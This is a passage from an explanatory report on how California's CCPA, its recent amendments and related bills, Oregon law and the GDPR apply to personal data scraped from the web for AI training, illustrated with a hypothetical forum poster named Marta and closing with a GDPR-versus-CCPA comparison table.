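| Know | The information a company has collected, its sources, its purposes and who receives it, up to twice a year | The company must be able to verify who is asking |
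| Delete | Erasure of information collected from them | Until the end of 2026, it doesn't reach information from other sources |
| Correct | Changes to inaccurate information | The company can refuse if it finds the information more likely right than wrong |
| Limit | Use of sensitive information only for the service requested and a few other purposes, such as security | The notice rules exempt companies that don't use it to infer characteristics about people |

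The agency lists public availability as a ground for refusing any of these requests, so a developer could turn Marta down on all four.

SB 923 will close the gap in the right to delete when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Until then, a company that copied a page from Common Crawl can answer a deletion request by saying it collected nothing from the person asking. Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained* (2026) describes the new right as covering information collected "from or about" the consumer. The agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy, sponsored the bill, and the governor approved it on 27 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026).

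Under SB 923, a company complies for this newly covered information if it keeps a record of the request and the minimum data needed to keep the information deleted. Sourcepoint notes that the bill doesn't prescribe how often a company must check incoming data. An AI developer that takes in a new crawl every month would have to check each crawl, probably with a list of hashed identifiers like the one described earlier.

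SB 923 would help the person whose medical records leaked, but not Marta, because it would extend deletion only to "non-exempt" information, according to CalPrivacy's *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 923* (2026) lists the law's exclusions from "personal information" among the remaining loopholes.

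The right to limit does little to restrict training on scraped text. Health information counts as sensitive only if a business has "collected and analyzed" it concerning a consumer's health, and a developer can argue that it never analyzed anyone's health.

Under the regulations, a company doesn't have to notify people if it doesn't collect their information directly from them and doesn't sell or share it. A California developer that scrapes text for its own training therefore has to give people less notice than Article 14 of the GDPR requires, even for information outside the exemption.

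The CCPA requires the collection, use and retention of personal data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to purposes that people would expect or have agreed to, which is its closest equivalent to the GDPR's necessity test. Few patients would expect a company to train a chatbot on their leaked medical records, so a regulator could use this rule against a developer that knowingly kept them. Individuals could not sue under the rule, because the CCPA allows private suits only over data breaches.

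### Personal information inside a model

Since 1 January 2025, the CCPA has stated that personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", as well as in paper, video and compressed files. AB 1008 added this language (Willkie, *California Enacts 17 AI Bills in 2024*, 2024). Mahoney's memo to the California Privacy Protection Agency's board, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation* (2024), presented the change as underscoring existing law.

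The CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked the governor to veto the bill. It called the wording "inaccurate and misleading" and complained that the bill did not define an AI system. Francis, Do and Gray also see ambiguities in how existing privacy rights apply to language models, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*

California's position is closer to that of the EDPB than to that of Hamburg's regulator, which argued that a language model contains no personal data. But the EDPB considers how likely it is that someone can get a person's data out of the model, while under the California wording the system only has to be capable of producing it, as almost any large model trained on raw web text is.

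AB 1008 added AI systems that can output personal information to the formats the CCPA covers, but it didn't change the exemption for publicly available information. If Marta's diagnosis is exempt on the forum page, it is presumably exempt in a model that learned it from that page. The amendment therefore matters most for models trained on customers' chats, purchased records or leaked files. It doesn't specify how a company should delete information from a model, including whether an output filter is enough or the company has to try machine unlearning.

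It may also matter for invented claims. If a chatbot generated a claim that Marta had a criminal record when she had none, no exemption would seem to apply, because the claim would not be truthful and nobody would have made it public. She could ask the company to correct it. The company could reply that it stores no such claim and that the model generated it in response to a prompt. If her argument succeeded, California law would protect her better against a false statement than against a true one about her illness.

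### Data brokers and the Delete Act

The Delete Act of 2023 lets Californians use a single request to ask every registered data broker to delete their personal information. A data broker is a business that knowingly collects and sells the personal information of people with whom it has no direct relationship. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on 1 January 2026. Its *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) puts the number of active brokers at more than 600. Since 1 August, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and act on each within 45 days of receiving it. More than 500,000 Californians had registered by late August, according to MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026).

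A developer that scrapes text only to train its own models doesn't sell the text, so it isn't a broker, and DROP requests don't apply to it. A firm that sells scraped profiles or datasets to AI developers could be a broker. But the Delete Act takes its definition of personal information from the CCPA (Mahoney 2026, *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*), so a broker can also keep Marta's public post after she has asked for deletion.

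### Risk assessments

Regulations in force since January 2026 require businesses to assess privacy risks before they start certain kinds of processing, two of which could apply to training on scraped text. One is any processing of sensitive personal information. The other is processing personal information to train technology that recognises faces or emotions, or that will make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire, without real human involvement.

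The rule on training depends on what the business "intends to use" the data for, including uses it permits or advertises to others. The maker of a general chatbot model could fall under the rule by marketing the model to employers for automatically selecting job applicants, but a company that trains a chatbot only to answer questions probably would not.

The assessment must state a specific purpose, and "to improve our services" is too generic under the regulations. It must also identify the minimum personal information needed, the sources, the approximate number of people, the likely harms and the planned safeguards, for which the regulations suggest differential privacy as one option. The aim is to restrict or prohibit processing whose privacy risks outweigh its benefits. This is similar to the GDPR's balancing test, but the California assessment does not cover text that falls under the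 public-information exemption.

A corpus of billions of pages almost certainly contains some leaked or otherwise non-exempt health records and identity numbers. Processing sensitive information of that kind triggers the assessment requirement, so a developer would be unwise to skip the assessment on the assumption that everything in its corpus is public.

Businesses have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before the rules took effect. They must send the agency summary information about assessments from 2026 and 2027 by 1 April 2028. The agency or the state's attorney general can require a business to submit a full report within 30 days, but these reports aren't normally made public.

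### Publishing what is in the training data

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of its training data. It applies to non-profits too, and covers systems released since 2022. Developers have usually kept their training sources secret for competitive reasons, as the National Law Review observed, and those sources have been at the centre of lawsuits over copyright and privacy.

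The summary has to give the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, when the developer collected it and whether the developer cleaned it. It also has to state whether the datasets include personal information as the CCPA defines it.

That cross-reference weakens the disclosure. A developer whose corpus contained millions of posts like Marta's could truthfully report that they include no personal information, because they were all publicly available. A reader who doesn't know the definition would conclude that the corpus names nobody.

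OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries that describe their data in broad categories, such as public web pages and licensed material, without listing sites. Marta could not learn from them whether either company had used the running forum. She could find out if the companies published the searchable list of sources that the EDPB recommends.

xAI, the company behind Grok, sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013. It argued that the law forced it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on.

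### Is the exemption too broad?

Hong and colleagues argue that lawmakers should rethink the definition of "publicly available" so that it limits AI built on indiscriminate scraping. They think regulating a dataset is more effective than dealing with the harms of each model, because many models can be trained on the same dataset. They also doubt that opt-out tools amount to meaningful consent, since people have to know that their information is in a dataset before they can opt out.

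The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom the Assembly committee quotes, bases his case on obscurity. People who talk in a café don't expect strangers to write down what they say, even though anyone could listen. Similarly, anyone can read a post on a small forum, but few people would find it until a company copied it into something that millions can query.

SB 435, introduced by Senator Aisha Wahab, would have narrowed the exemption by deleting the passing-on clause and removing the words "a business has a reasonable basis to believe" from the open-publication clause. The advocacy group Consumer Reports supported the bill because almost anything a person tells a company arguably falls under the passing-on clause unless the person forbids the company to repeat it. Mahoney recommended that the agency support it too, partly because of mass scraping. She argued that whether someone has made information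 public is a question of fact, and that a company's belief shouldn't decide it.

A coalition of business associations replied that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive information, and that the California constitution protects access to public records. It also argued that a company can't investigate how each fact became public, so without the "reasonable basis" wording it could break the law through an error it couldn't have discovered. The coalition's example of what the passing-on clause protects was a speaker list that an event organiser publishes using details the speakers provided.

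The constitutional argument did not persuade the committee. The coalition had cited *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that stopped companies from selling certain data for marketing but let others use the same data. The committee answered that SB 435 did not discriminate in this way. It also reasoned that a right of access to government information does not guarantee a right to profit from personal information.

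The practical objection is the stronger one, especially for a developer with billions of pages. It justifies keeping the "reasonable basis" wording, but it is a much weaker reason to keep the passing-on clause, under which it makes no difference that Jonas never agreed to appear on the forum. Lawmakers could protect lists of speakers with a narrower rule about disclosures made for publication, since speakers know that an organiser will publish their details.

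Neither change would have affected what Marta wrote about herself, since she published it. SB 435 would mainly have helped people whom others write about. An Assembly committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, so the current wording remains law. Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1542, a separate bill on sensitive personal information, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026).

### Oregon's approach

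Oregon's privacy law differs from California's. It has covered many non-profits since July 2025, and its main threshold is the number of residents whose data an organisation processes, so an organisation can meet it by scraping alone. The law also requires organisations to get consent before processing sensitive data.

Oregon also exempts public information, including information that a controller reasonably understands the consumer made public, but it has no equivalent of California's passing-on clause. Marta would therefore probably get no more protection in Oregon than in California, but Jonas would have a better case. In December 2024, Oregon's attorney general issued guidance warning that companies may need explicit consent to train AI on sensitive data, and that a company using someone else's dataset may be responsible for the data in it.

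### Lawsuits over scraping for AI

The CCPA gives people no right to sue over scraping, so plaintiffs have relied on other laws, such as those on wiretapping, negligence and unfair competition. In 2023, several groups filed class actions in federal court in California accusing AI companies of taking millions of people's personal information from the web.

The plaintiffs in the first case against OpenAI dropped it within months. A judge dismissed another in May 2024 because the complaint was so long and unfocused that he could hardly assess its claims, and the plaintiffs did not file a new version. A similar case against Google continued only as a copyright case after a judge dismissed the original complaint. No judge in these cases ruled on whether training on public posts violates people's privacy.

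Clearview's opponents did better because Illinois has a biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in Clearview's database a 23% stake in the company, worth roughly $50 million at the time. Site owners can also sue scrapers for breaching their terms, as Reddit did in 2025 when it accused Anthropic of scraping its users' posts. Such a suit may protect the site's business, but it doesn't give Marta any rights of her own.

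### The GDPR and the CCPA on the same post

In the table's scenario, a large company takes Marta's thread from Common Crawl to train a chatbot. Velm is in the EU in the GDPR column and in California in the CCPA column.

| Question | GDPR | CCPA |
|---|---|---|
| Does the law cover the post? | Yes, all of it is personal data | Mostly not, since Marta posted it openly |
| Would a non-profit that built the corpus have to comply? | Yes, if it otherwise falls within the GDPR's scope | Generally not |
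| Does the company need a legal basis? | Yes, usually legitimate interest | No |
| Can it use Marta's diagnosis? | Only under an Article 9 exception, probably because she made it public | Yes, since the exemption covers sensitive information |
| Is Jonas protected? | Yes, as he is identifiable | Probably not, unless he restricted what Marta could pass on |
| Must the company tell Marta? | Yes, though a public notice will probably do | No |
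| Can she have the post deleted? | Yes, if her objection succeeds or another ground for erasure applies | The company can refuse, even after SB 923 takes effect |
| Can a trained model hold personal data? | Often, according to the EDPB, though Hamburg's regulator disagrees | Yes, but information that is exempt on the page is presumably exempt in the model |
| Can she sue? | Yes, including for compensation | Only over a data breach |
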